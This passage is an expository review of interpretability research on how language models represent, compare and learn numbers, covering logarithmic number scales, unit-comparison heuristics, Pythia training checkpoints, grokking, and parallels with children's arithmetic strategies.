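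The first two rows are harder to interpret. A single direction changed the answer 94% of the time, but the complete vector, which includes that direction, almost never did. Something else in the vector must counteract the change. The direction can control the answer, but the model may not normally depend on it as much. The researchers found it by searching for whatever changes the answer as intended, and they acknowledge that such searches can find shortcuts. They used 128 training examples because one search with only 16 scored 100% on those examples but 69% on new ones.

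The result direction in layer 15 has a similar weakness. The researchers fitted it to cases in which the first number had changed, and it worked on all new cases of that kind but on only about two thirds of the others. The model may use more than one direction to represent which number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues also don't claim that the model needs these components, since it might reach the same answer in other ways.

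The experiments don't show how Qwen compares close numbers, because they used pairs with different first digits and a gap of at least 10 to make the effects easy to measure. A rough position on a plane may be enough to compare 99 with 61 but not 72 with 71. Qwen also ranks 72 above 71 correctly, but it might do this by comparing the tens digits first and the ones digits only if the tens are equal.

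With three numbers, the model appears to check at each number whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, this is true at 70 but not at 55. The last number for which it is true is the maximum, and the researchers suggest that the model may find the maximum this way. One attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number, but they have not worked out how. The evidence is weaker than for two numbers because many of the swaps shifted the logits without changing the answer.

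### Straight and compressed number lines

Hindupur and colleagues call Qwen's representation linear because each number's size lies along one direction. The numbers' positions along that direction follow a logarithmic curve fairly closely, though, so the step from 10 to 20 is about as large as the step from 40 to 80.

Researchers have disagreed about this spacing. Some found that models compress large numbers, while others could read values with a simple linear probe and concluded that the scale was linear. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the linear and logarithmic scales by measuring the distances between the model's vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distance between two numbers *a* and *b* depends on *a* − *b* if the scale is linear, and on their ratio if it is logarithmic, because log *a* − log *b* = log(*a*/*b*).

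The logarithmic scale fitted better than the even scale in all the later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the Llama layers where it fitted best, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, against 14% to 32% for the even scale. It also fitted better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the fit was looser. Cacioli argues that the earlier findings are compatible with this result, because a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short range and a probe can still read values from it.

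The study is less informative about the waves that models use in addition. Of its 26 numbers, 16 are multiples of 10. A wave with period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at every multiple of 10, so these waves can't affect the distances between those 16 numbers, which make up more than a third of the distances measured. The study also doesn't directly contradict GPT-J's almost straight line for the numbers from 0 to 99, because that line is one direction in an early layer of another model, over a much shorter range, while Cacioli measured distances between whole vectors.

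A compressed scale is better suited to comparison than to addition. Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, but adding the logarithms of 36 and 59 gives the logarithm of their product, 2,124. A model that stores size this way would have to undo the compression before adding, or use another representation.

Compression also makes large numbers harder to tell apart, since 98 and 99 are much closer on a logarithmic scale than 8 and 9. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call Weber's law. The smallest difference a person can reliably notice is a fixed share of the size, roughly 10% to 25% for numbers. Cacioli tested language models for this pattern with questions that express the two numbers differently, such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the numbers differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the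 other. Its estimated threshold was 20%, with a margin of error from 4% to 36%. Mistral's was 53%, although it represents numbers with the same kind of spacing. When the numbers were written as ordinary digits and Mistral had to choose between A and B, it was right only half the time because it favoured one position regardless of the numbers.

Moving Llama's activity along the direction for size had the clearest effect in early layers. In layer 5, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as moving the activity in a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern is strongest, it had little more effect than a random change. This would make sense if comparison, like addition, stops relying on the original number tokens about halfway through the network. But Cacioli derived each direction from only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions,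 where many directions fit those numbers perfectly, so the test could have missed the one the model uses.

The compression may come from the training text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a sample of web pages and found that small ones are much more common. According to the fitted curve, 10 appears about six times as often as 100. A system that has to represent common numbers precisely and rare ones roughly would benefit from a compressed scale, but Cacioli did not change the training text to test whether the spacing changes with it.

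### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

With units, the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two lengths or masses is larger. The correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

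where *r* is the numeral and *s* the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the numerals contribute 1.96 in favour of the first length and the units contribute 2 in favour of the second. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer, but only just.

A model with a cruder rule might use only the facts that the first numeral is larger and the second unit is larger. Both are true of 130 cm and 1.2 m, where the first length is longer, but they are also true of pairs where the second length is longer. The model would give the same answer for both kinds of pair and get one kind wrong.

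The models' accuracy is high when the margin is large and drops sharply when it is close to zero. To find out what drives their choices, the researchers used several sets of clues to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences each set explains for metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the two lengths differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

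| Clues | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| The exact differences between numerals and between units | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

A low figure for close comparisons is partly to be expected, because the exact margin varies little among them. The more informative result is that two yes-or-no facts predict most of the model's preferences. If Qwen3-4B converted both lengths to metres, its choices would depend on the margin, but in close cases they hardly do.

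Sasaki and colleagues also searched the residual stream for separate parts representing the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. When they replaced each part with activity from other questions, Qwen3-4B gave the answer they predicted 88% to 96% of the time in the layers they report, compared with 50% for guessing. Parts meant to represent the two complete lengths worked less well. However, they made their predictions by adding the exact differences, which is equivalent to comparing the complete lengths. The experiment therefore supports separate processing of numerals and units, but the evidence for crude rules comes from the errors on close comparisons.

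The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, after Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic, but it contains far fewer important rules than the one for arithmetic. Cacioli's results also suggest that models lack a reliable common scale for units. Llama and Mistral represent "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" less similarly than two different durations in the same unit, and both models did no better than chance when comparing durations and distances in mixed units.

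Models can avoid the problem by writing out the unit conversion. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, first converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and then chose correctly. When the lengths were far apart, it sometimes just wrote that one was much larger.

### When a probe does better than the model

Scientific notation creates a similar difficulty, because 5.7 × 10² consists of a numeral and a scale. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters compared such numbers with ordinary ones, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" After seeing one solved example, they were right 50% to 70% of the time, but they made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. The larger GPT-4.1 reached 94%, and its errors were also most common when the numbers were close.

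Linear probes of the models' activity identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. Mistral-7B answered at chance level, while a probe of its activity was right 96% of the time. Probes could also estimate the size of each number, with a typical error of about 2% for numbers in these questions and 19% for numbers in scientific papers.

As with sums, a probe that successfully identifies the larger number may be making the comparison itself. On the plane that Hindupur and colleagues describe in Qwen2.5, a linear probe could find the larger number before any comparison neuron had fired. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In four of the seven models, a probe for the comparison did much better on close numbers than a method that estimated each number's size separately and then compared the estimates. They infer that these models probably do compare the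 numbers internally.

Some of the wrong answers have a simpler cause. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, the position of the correct answer in the solved example. When the researchers reversed the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first, so it was copying the position and ignoring the sizes. Giving the models up to five examples improved all of them, but the small ones still guessed when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

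Fine-tuning on these comparisons raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Also training the models to make the larger number easier for a probe to read raised it to 95%. This extra gain suggests that clearer internal information can help a model answer, although only six of the seven models improved and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the comparisons alone, which is consistent with the models already representing the numbers' sizes and mainly needing to learn to use them.

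## Do the arithmetic mechanisms form gradually during training?

Most of the studies so far examined models after training had ended. To see how a mechanism develops, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Few developers publish them, but Pythia, a family of open models, comes with 154 checkpoints for each model size. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers 300 billion.

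### The heuristic neurons of Pythia-6.9B

Nikankin and colleagues used these checkpoints to follow the heuristic neurons of Pythia-6.9B. They started at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which they found good arithmetic performance, and examined one every 10,000 steps until the end of training, 13 checkpoints in all.

They first checked when the final neurons appeared. For each neuron that matches a heuristic in the finished model, they tested whether it matched the same heuristic at earlier checkpoints. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 at the end of training counts as present at step 63,000 only if it already passed the test for that range. Some of the final neurons were in place at the first checkpoint, and the share in place grew gradually from then on.

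This smooth rise is in an average over all the neurons, so we can infer little from it about any one of them. The average would still have risen smoothly if each neuron had acquired its pattern suddenly, but at a different time from the others.

The model might also have had important heuristic neurons that it later lost. To test this, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all the heuristic neurons of that checkpoint and once with only those that survive to the end of training. On average across checkpoints, the second value was 79% of the first. So the model did have other heuristic neurons during training, but they contributed much less.

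The third test looked for a different mechanism, such as a table of memorised sums, that might have produced the early answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers repeated their removal experiment on 50 correctly solved problems for each operation, removing 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer. Removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did far less damage. So from step 23,000 on, the model needed the matching neurons to solve these problems. A separate mechanism that worked without them would have kept some answers right, but the test doesn't rule out a second mechanism that depended on the same neurons.

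Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the bag of heuristics emerges steadily and does not replace an earlier mechanism, but their evidence supports this only for the period they studied. Their first checkpoint is from step 23,000, when the model had read 48 billion tokens, about 16% of its training data. They did not study Pythia's 33 earlier checkpoints, so the model could have started with memorised sums and abandoned them before step 23,000.

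The tests also cover only problems that the model solves, and even the finished model gets most additions, subtractions and multiplications wrong. The solved problems can differ between checkpoints, so the results don't track a fixed set of problems through training.

Finally, the 79% combines all types of heuristic, without separate figures for the neurons that estimate the size of the answer and those that respond to its last digit. The model could have come to depend more on one group and less on the other without changing the total.

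### Comparing years after two billion tokens

Other work on Pythia covers the missing early period, but for comparison rather than addition. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) gave the models 200 unfinished sentences about spans of years, like those in Hanna and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, and measured how strongly the models favored later years at each checkpoint.

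The models began to favour later years soon after training on about 2 billion tokens, at roughly step 1,000. All models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task at about the same rate. Adding is harder, so its mechanisms may start forming later, but a model can evidently form a mechanism for numbers long before step 23,000.

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. These circuits contain attention heads called induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as 12 after 11. Both kinds appeared at about the same time as the ability to complete the sentences.

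The successor heads later weakened, but performance did not decline. In Pythia-160m, head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head until it lost this behaviour towards the end of training, when head 0 of layer 11 became a stronger successor head. The circuits grew more similar to the final circuit during training, though the similarity often fluctuated as some components dropped out and others joined.

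If the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B move between neurons in the same way, the first test by Nikankin and colleagues would date them too late, because it would count a heuristic as missing whenever a different neuron was responsible for it.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the method a circuit uses can stay the same while its components change. They tested this directly only on sentences in which the model has to supply a name, such as "Mary". There, the known steps of the method continued to account for most of the effect at each stage of the circuit. They didn't run the same test on comparing years, where their evidence shows only that performance can hold up when the attention heads change. GPT-2 small compares years mainly in its late MLPs, and Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP as one block, so the neurons that make the comparison might have stayed the same or changed completely.

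### A strong wave can hide an unreadable digit

While Nikankin and colleagues looked at the neurons that use information about numbers, Fu and colleagues studied how a model acquires that information. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer, and examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999.

They measured two things. One is the strength of the waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 across the embeddings. A wave that is much stronger than those with similar periods appears as a spike on a chart. The other is whether a linear probe can read the residue, for example the last digit, from a number's embedding. The researchers adjust the probe's accuracy for guessing:

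κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

where *T* is the number of possible residues. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100%. A score of 85.4% for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Every system they examined had the spikes, including large transformers, language models of other designs and older methods that learn one vector per word. (They did not examine OLMo 2 32B, in which Kadlčík and colleagues had found little of the wave pattern.) Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had them, so word frequency alone can produce a spike, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103.

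Fu and colleagues proved that a wave is necessary for a readable residue but not sufficient. If an embedding contains no wave with period *T* or a whole fraction of it, a linear probe can do no better than guess the residue. But the wave can be as strong as one likes and the probe may still do hardly better than guess. Their proof places each number *n* on a line at the position

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its last digit)

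Suppose *A* is 5 and *B* is 0.03. Then 36 is at 30.09, 46 at 30.12 and 37 at 35.09. All the numbers that end in 6 lie between 30 and 33, well apart from those that end in 7, so a probe can separate them easily. If *B* is 31 instead, 36 moves to 123, next to 40 at 124 and far from 46 at 154. A linear probe with ten possible answers can divide the line into at most ten stretches, and each long stretch now contains numbers with every last digit.

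The strength of the period-10 wave depends only on *A*, so it is the same in both cases. The example is a little artificial because a larger *B* also strengthens the waves with other periods. With *B* at 31, the period-10 spike has only about 2.6 times the power of its neighbours.

An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory, developed an even stronger period-10 wave than the transformer when trained on the same text. But probes on the LSTM did no better than chance for any residue, while probes on the transformer scored 96% for whether a number was odd or even and 85% for its last digit. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit are spread so widely along some directions that they overlap with numbers with other last digits.

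Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding connections that carry each layer's input past the layer, much like a transformer's residual stream, raised the scores to 85% for odd versus even and 39% for the last digit. So the original failure had more to do with the network's design than with its size.

This result calls for some caution about the earlier evidence for waves, because spikes on a chart aren't enough to show that a model has learned last digits. Experiments that change the waves inside a model and observe its answers, such as those on GPT-J's helix, don't have this problem.

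### How ordinary text teaches last digits

Most web pages contain few written-out sums, so a model has to learn about last digits largely from other clues. To find out which ones matter, Fu and colleagues changed the training text or limited how much of it the model could see at once. They kept the model and the training method the same. The spikes barely changed in any version, but the scores for the last digit did:

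| What the model could learn from | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| The original text | 85.4% |
| No more than 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Stretches of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No more than 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Stretches of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Stretches of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random | About 0% |

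In the swapped version, the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents. These numbers kept their natural order but had no connection to the words around them. The fall from 85.4% to 28.8% suggests that the surrounding words are an important clue. For example, "about" probably occurs more often before 50 than before 47.

Other numbers in the same text are another clue. The score was 45.0% when two numbers were never visible to the model together, and it rose as more numbers became visible. No single clue accounts for the full score. In the random version, which kept only each number's frequency, nothing readable remained.

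A low score can mean that the information is present in a form the linear probe can't use. On the original text, the score was 85.4% for the last digit but only 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe has trouble with the remainder because it has to group 1 with 6, and these lie on opposite sides of the period-10 circle.

Probe accuracy for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in these small models. In all eight published models that the researchers tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a number was odd or even, its remainder after division by 5 and its last digit. Probes could also read the remainder after division by 3 from Llama-3-8B's embeddings (99.8%), but not the remainder after division by 7. If some of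 that model's neurons respond to multiples of 7, either later layers must work out which numbers are multiples of 7 or the probe must have missed that information in the embeddings.

Fu and colleagues also tracked the transformer during training. For periods 2, 5 and 10, the strength of the waves and the accuracy of the probes both rose smoothly from the start. This is the most direct evidence that a language model learns the ingredients for a ones-digit pathway gradually, but it comes from one small model and concerns only what the embeddings contain. The researchers considered their models too small and too briefly trained to test for general mathematical ability.

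Two of the models were trained further on additions of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the one that had learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. Readable residues may explain the difference, but the second model had also missed everything else that text teaches about numbers, including which are large and which are small.

### When a model learns only sums

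In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, and the arithmetic mechanisms did not form gradually. They trained each version with two optimizers (the rules for adjusting a network's weights), Muon and AdamW, and used two random starting points, or seeds, with each optimizer.

One version used numbers of up to nine digits, which Llama's tokenizer splits into groups of three. All of these runs improved smoothly and reached nearly perfect accuracy, and probes could read the last digit almost perfectly. The other version used sums in which both operands and the answer are below 1,000, so every number is one token. There are only about 500,000 such sums, and each model went through them roughly 1,000 times.

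In this second version, the outcome depended on the random seed. With AdamW and one seed, the model first learned the training sums perfectly and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly began to solve new ones. With the other seed, it never solved new sums or fully learned the training sums. The waves also differed from run to run, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance.

The researchers attribute the contrast to the way longer sums wrap around. In 147,600 + 255,700 = 403,300, the last three-digit groups add up to 1,300, so the model has to write 300 and carry 1. Each group of the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000, and waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 suit this task because those numbers divide 1,000. A sum like 147 + 255 = 402 doesn't wrap around, so the task doesn't favour these periods over others.

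If this is right, a different number base should produce different waves. The researchers tested six-digit addition in three bases. With probes, they could recover remainders for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but none in base 16. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, which lets a model split the task into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2. This fits the results, though it is a little surprising that the model did not learn to separate odd from even in base 16, where the last digit still determines whether a number is odd.

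The same reasoning may explain why, in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-2 XL developed no short waves when it was trained only on sums up to 520. Llama 3 also represents each number below 1,000 as a single token, yet its embeddings of these numbers contain clear waves, which it probably learned from ordinary text.

### Sudden accuracy from a gradual mechanism

In what researchers call grokking, a network first learns its training examples while failing on new ones, and much later starts to solve the new ones within a short time. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers from 0 to 112 and wrap around at 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until around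 epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples) and then rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds angles on circles, using five main frequencies. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could track the mechanism separately from accuracy. At each point in training, they measured how well the network did with only the waves at these five frequencies, and how well it did with only those waves removed. Removing them should hardly matter while the network answers from memory, and should matter more as the circuit develops. Both measures changed smoothly well before the jump in accuracy.

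Training had three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its examples. The circuit for adding angles then formed until about epoch 9,400. In the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the network's weights, removed the memorised part. Without such a constraint, grokking did not occur. The jump in accuracy came during this last phase, when the circuit was already complete.

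Suppose, for example, that the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 4 points over all others, but the memorised part adds random amounts of up to 8 points to the wrong answers for a new sum. The network then usually gets the sum wrong. Once weight decay shrinks the random amounts below 4, the network gets nearly every sum right, although the circuit has not changed.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add numbers that wrap around at 23. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, but only one remains by the end of training. They proved, for a simplified network, that the frequency that starts out strongest in a neuron, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially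 faster than the rest, so a tiny difference in the starting weights can determine which frequency the neuron ends up with.

He et al. also divide grokking into three stages, but in their version the network memorises in the first stage and gets better at new sums in the other two. Weight decay mainly removes leftover noise in the second stage, then refines the waves in the third.

Sudden jumps are more likely in these toy networks than in language models, because the toy networks see the same few thousand sums repeatedly and can memorise them all. A language model reads much more varied text, with clues about numbers spread throughout it. Fu and colleagues suggest this is why they found no jump during training on text. Their addition results fit this explanation, since the jump occurred only with the small set of sums that the model saw 1,000 times. But the two sets of sums also differed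 in how many tokens each number takes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the tokenizer.

### Learning the steps before the digits

A model that writes out its working has to learn a procedure as well as individual results. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) describes training a small model with 86 million parameters on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The solutions follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method in which students calculate from left to right and correct earlier digits when a carry occurs. For 147+255, the model would first add 1+2=3 and 4+5=9 to get 39. It would then add 7+5=12, write the 2 and carry the 1, which turns 39 into 40 and gives 402.

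Training had three phases. Accuracy on new problems was below 10% in the first, rose to about 60% in the second and ended above 80% in the third. The model mastered addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, and division last. Overall accuracy averages these four operations, which improved at different times, so it could look smoother than the progress on any one of them.

To test whether the model used its written steps, Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked its attention to an earlier step while it wrote a later one. They compared blocking a step that the calculation needs with blocking an irrelevant one. Even before accuracy began to rise, blocking the needed step did more harm. At that point, the model was following the right procedure but often got small calculations wrong, and the errors carried through to the answer.

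Between steps 3,000 and 12,500, the model got better at the small calculations. Probes read the right digit more accurately just before the model wrote it, mainly in the last layers, and the logit lens showed the right digit scoring increasingly higher than the alternatives. This part of the study is most comparable to one-step addition, because the model has to produce each small result in a single pass.

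The steep rise in accuracy could come from a more gradual improvement in these small calculations. Suppose a problem needs five of them and their errors are independent. If the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves 8% of problems. At 90% it solves 59%, and at 96% it solves 82%.

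## Does a model's reliance on each strategy shift as it learns?

A model's reliance on two mechanisms can change greatly even if both form gradually. For example, a model might depend mostly on the rough size of a sum early in training and use exact last digits only later. Developmental psychologists have studied similar shifts in children, who usually know several ways to solve the same arithmetic problem.

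### How children choose between strategies

For about 15 years, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by starting at the larger number and counting up by the smaller. For 3+6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". They called this the min strategy because the child counts up by the minimum of the two numbers. If children always add this way, their solution times should rise steadily with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America found that they did.

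Robert Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, explains why this evidence was misleading. He timed young children on simple additions and asked them how they got their answers. Averaged over all the problems, the times still fitted the min strategy well. But the children reported five different strategies, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most of them used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of problems. Their times supported these reports. The min strategy explained 86% of the variation in times on problems where children reported using it, but less than 40% where they reported any other strategy.

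Siegler also describes a computer simulation of how children choose. Each strategy has a strength, which depends on how fast and accurate it has been, and

P(strategy) = its strength / the total strength of all strategies

If the simulation picks memory, it gives the remembered answer only when the link between problem and answer is strong enough. Otherwise it picks again. Each answer it gives strengthens that answer's link to the problem, so counting gradually becomes unnecessary. The more accurately the simulation counts, the sooner it can rely on memory.

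In another study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins watched children discover the min strategy. They gave 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered it, some in the first five sessions and others only near the end. Problems such as 24+3 had the greatest effect, because they take 27 counts from one but only three from 24. Within two sessions of the first such problems, the min strategy's share of trials that involved counting rose from 15% to 65%. The children kept using it when easier problems such as 7+4 returned.

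Siegler described the way strategies come and go as "overlapping waves" in 1996, according to *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012), which models the waves statistically in children learning to multiply. The share of problems a child solves with each strategy rises and falls like a wave, and several strategies are in use at any time. Macmillan's textbook diagram *The overlapping-waves model* shows children relying more on advanced strategies as they gain experience, and also discovering new ones.

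Alibali (1999), in *How Children Change Their Minds*, compared children's strategies for equations before and after a lesson, using both their speech and gestures, and found that their strategies could change gradually or abruptly.

### What a matching result in a network would be

To find overlapping waves in a network, researchers would have to identify at least two mechanisms active at the same checkpoint and measure how much the network's answers depend on each. They would then have to show that this dependence shifts from one mechanism to the other during training.

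Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, produced such a pattern in a small neural network that adds numbers from 1 to 5. The network can recall an answer or count on simulated fingers. It counts when its confidence in the recalled answer is too low, then trains on the result. Its use of finger-counting rose to a maximum as its accuracy climbed, peaked several more times, and fell to zero as recall replaced it. This is a clear example of a wave, but Rahman and Shrager built both strategies and the rule for switching between them into the network, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would develop anything similar from text.

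A more basic problem with the comparison to children is that a language model may use both the approximate-magnitude and ones-digit pathways for every answer. A child usually solves a problem with one strategy, so psychologists can count how often the child uses each, and the shares add up to 100%. In a model, researchers have to measure how much each pathway contributes, and both contributions can grow at the same time.

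The number of strategies visible in behaviour can also differ from the number of mechanisms behind it. In *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, Siegler (2006) describes German second graders who solved problems such as 18+5−5 in what looked like five ways, from calculating every step to saying "18" immediately. A simulation he built with a colleague reproduced all five with only two mechanisms, ordinary calculation and a shortcut that cancels the equal numbers. The other three patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted the calculation at different points.

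Models may also shift between strategies in a different order from children. Children move from counting towards memory, whereas the small networks in grokking experiments memorise first and learn a general method later.

### From familiar names to correct answers

The closest evidence from language models comes from questions about countries, films and people. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". A model could choose the country it has read about more often (France), always choose the first country named or always the last, or give the correct answer, Brazil.

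The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch for two passes over about 1 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so the researchers added varying amounts of correct comparison sentences to the training data.

At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts which of the two names the model will choose:

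log odds of the first name = *b* + *f* · log(*m*₁/*m*₂) + *g* · log(*v*₁/*v*₂)

Here *m* is the number of times each name has appeared in training so far, and *v* is its true value, such as the country's area. The constant *b* is positive if the model prefers the first name and negative if it prefers the last. For France and Brazil, with base-10 logarithms, the mentions term is 0.50 in favour of France and the area term is 1.19 in favour of Brazil, so a model with a large *f* and a small *g* would choose France. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders so that a preference for a particular country would not be mistaken for a preference for a position.

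Chan and colleagues measured how much each of the three clues matters by removing it from the regression and recording the drop in accuracy, which they call drop-one accuracy. Accuracy here means how often the regression predicts the model's choice, whether or not that choice is right. In a hypothetical example, the full regression predicts 90% of the model's choices and the regression without frequency predicts 75%, so the drop-one accuracy for frequency is 15 points.

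For questions about the areas of countries, the results depended on the share of comparison sentences in the training data:

| Comparison sentences | Frequency phase | Position phase | True area begins to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Short | Around step 2,500 |
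| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | None | Before step 1,000 |

The frequency phase ended by about step 1,000 of 7,560 in every case. With 1% comparison sentences, the drop-one accuracy for the true area reached 18 points by the end.

Memorising pairs doesn't explain the last phase. In a separate run, the researchers left 20% of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences, and the true area came to matter about as much for these pairs as for the others. Each country still appeared in other pairs, so the model could have learned a rough ranking of countries, but using such a ranking would still be a real comparison.

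The frequency phase comes from the uneven way people write about the world. When the researchers chose texts that mentioned all countries about equally often, the phase became much weaker. When they also balanced the comparison sentences, it nearly disappeared, and the model learned to answer correctly earlier than in the other setups. But choosing different texts also changes their topics, which may account for part of the effect.

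When countries were mentioned at their natural, uneven rates, the frequency bias weakened during training but did not disappear. Even late in training, the model was right more often when the correct country was also the one mentioned more often. In this respect the result resembles overlapping waves, because an early tendency still affected answers after a better one had become dominant.

### The same phases in larger models

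Chan and colleagues then applied the regression to 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo-2 models, which were trained on ordinary data without added comparison sentences. For country areas, frequency mattered briefly at the earliest checkpoints of all four models, followed by position. The 32-billion-parameter model began to follow the true areas after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never did, and continued to rely on position.

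Much of this would not be visible from accuracy alone. The 13-billion model was right 66.7% of the time at its first checkpoint, when it still showed the frequency bias, and 68.2% at 1 trillion tokens, when the true areas were starting to matter. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so a model can get many answers right by choosing the more familiar name. The 32-billion model also improved unevenly. Its accuracy reached 87% at 3 trillion tokens, fell to 80% at 3.5 trillion and ended at 84.5%.

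The researchers also tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, asking about both the larger and the smaller value in each. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important clue in 15 of the 18 versions. Those 15 included eight of the nine questions about the smaller value, where the familiar name is usually wrong, so the reliance on frequency did not simply reflect early knowledge of the answers. Some comparisons skipped a phase, but the phases mostly came in the same order.

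The first public checkpoints come after billions of training tokens, so the researchers reran the first 1,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter model. At step 200, frequency was already the most important clue for seven of the nine comparisons.

### One sum can look like two strategies

At some checkpoints, a model seems to use different clues for different questions. When asked which of two films had earned more, the 32-billion-parameter model at 1 trillion training tokens chose whichever film was listed first in 42% of pairs. In another 43%, it chose the correct film in both orders. It may have guessed by position on some pairs and known the answer to others.

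But a single sum can produce both kinds of answer. Suppose that the first position always adds 1 point. If the evidence about earnings adds 3 points to the right film, the model chooses that film in either position. If the evidence adds only 0.5 points, the model chooses whichever film comes first. Only the strength of the evidence differs between the two cases. The regression is also a sum of contributions, so its phases could equally reflect changing weights or a switch between methods.

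Drop-one accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the size of each contribution. A country's area and its number of mentions correlate at 0.62, so when the researchers remove one from the regression, the other can partly replace it. Position has no such substitute, because every pair appears in both orders. The measure may therefore understate the contributions of frequency and true value relative to that of position.

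These results are only suggestive for arithmetic. Chan and colleagues modelled the answers and did not look for the components that produce them. Removing a clue from the regression doesn't change anything inside the language model. They leave the mechanisms behind each phase to future work, including whether the position bias depends on attention heads that copy from the prompt.

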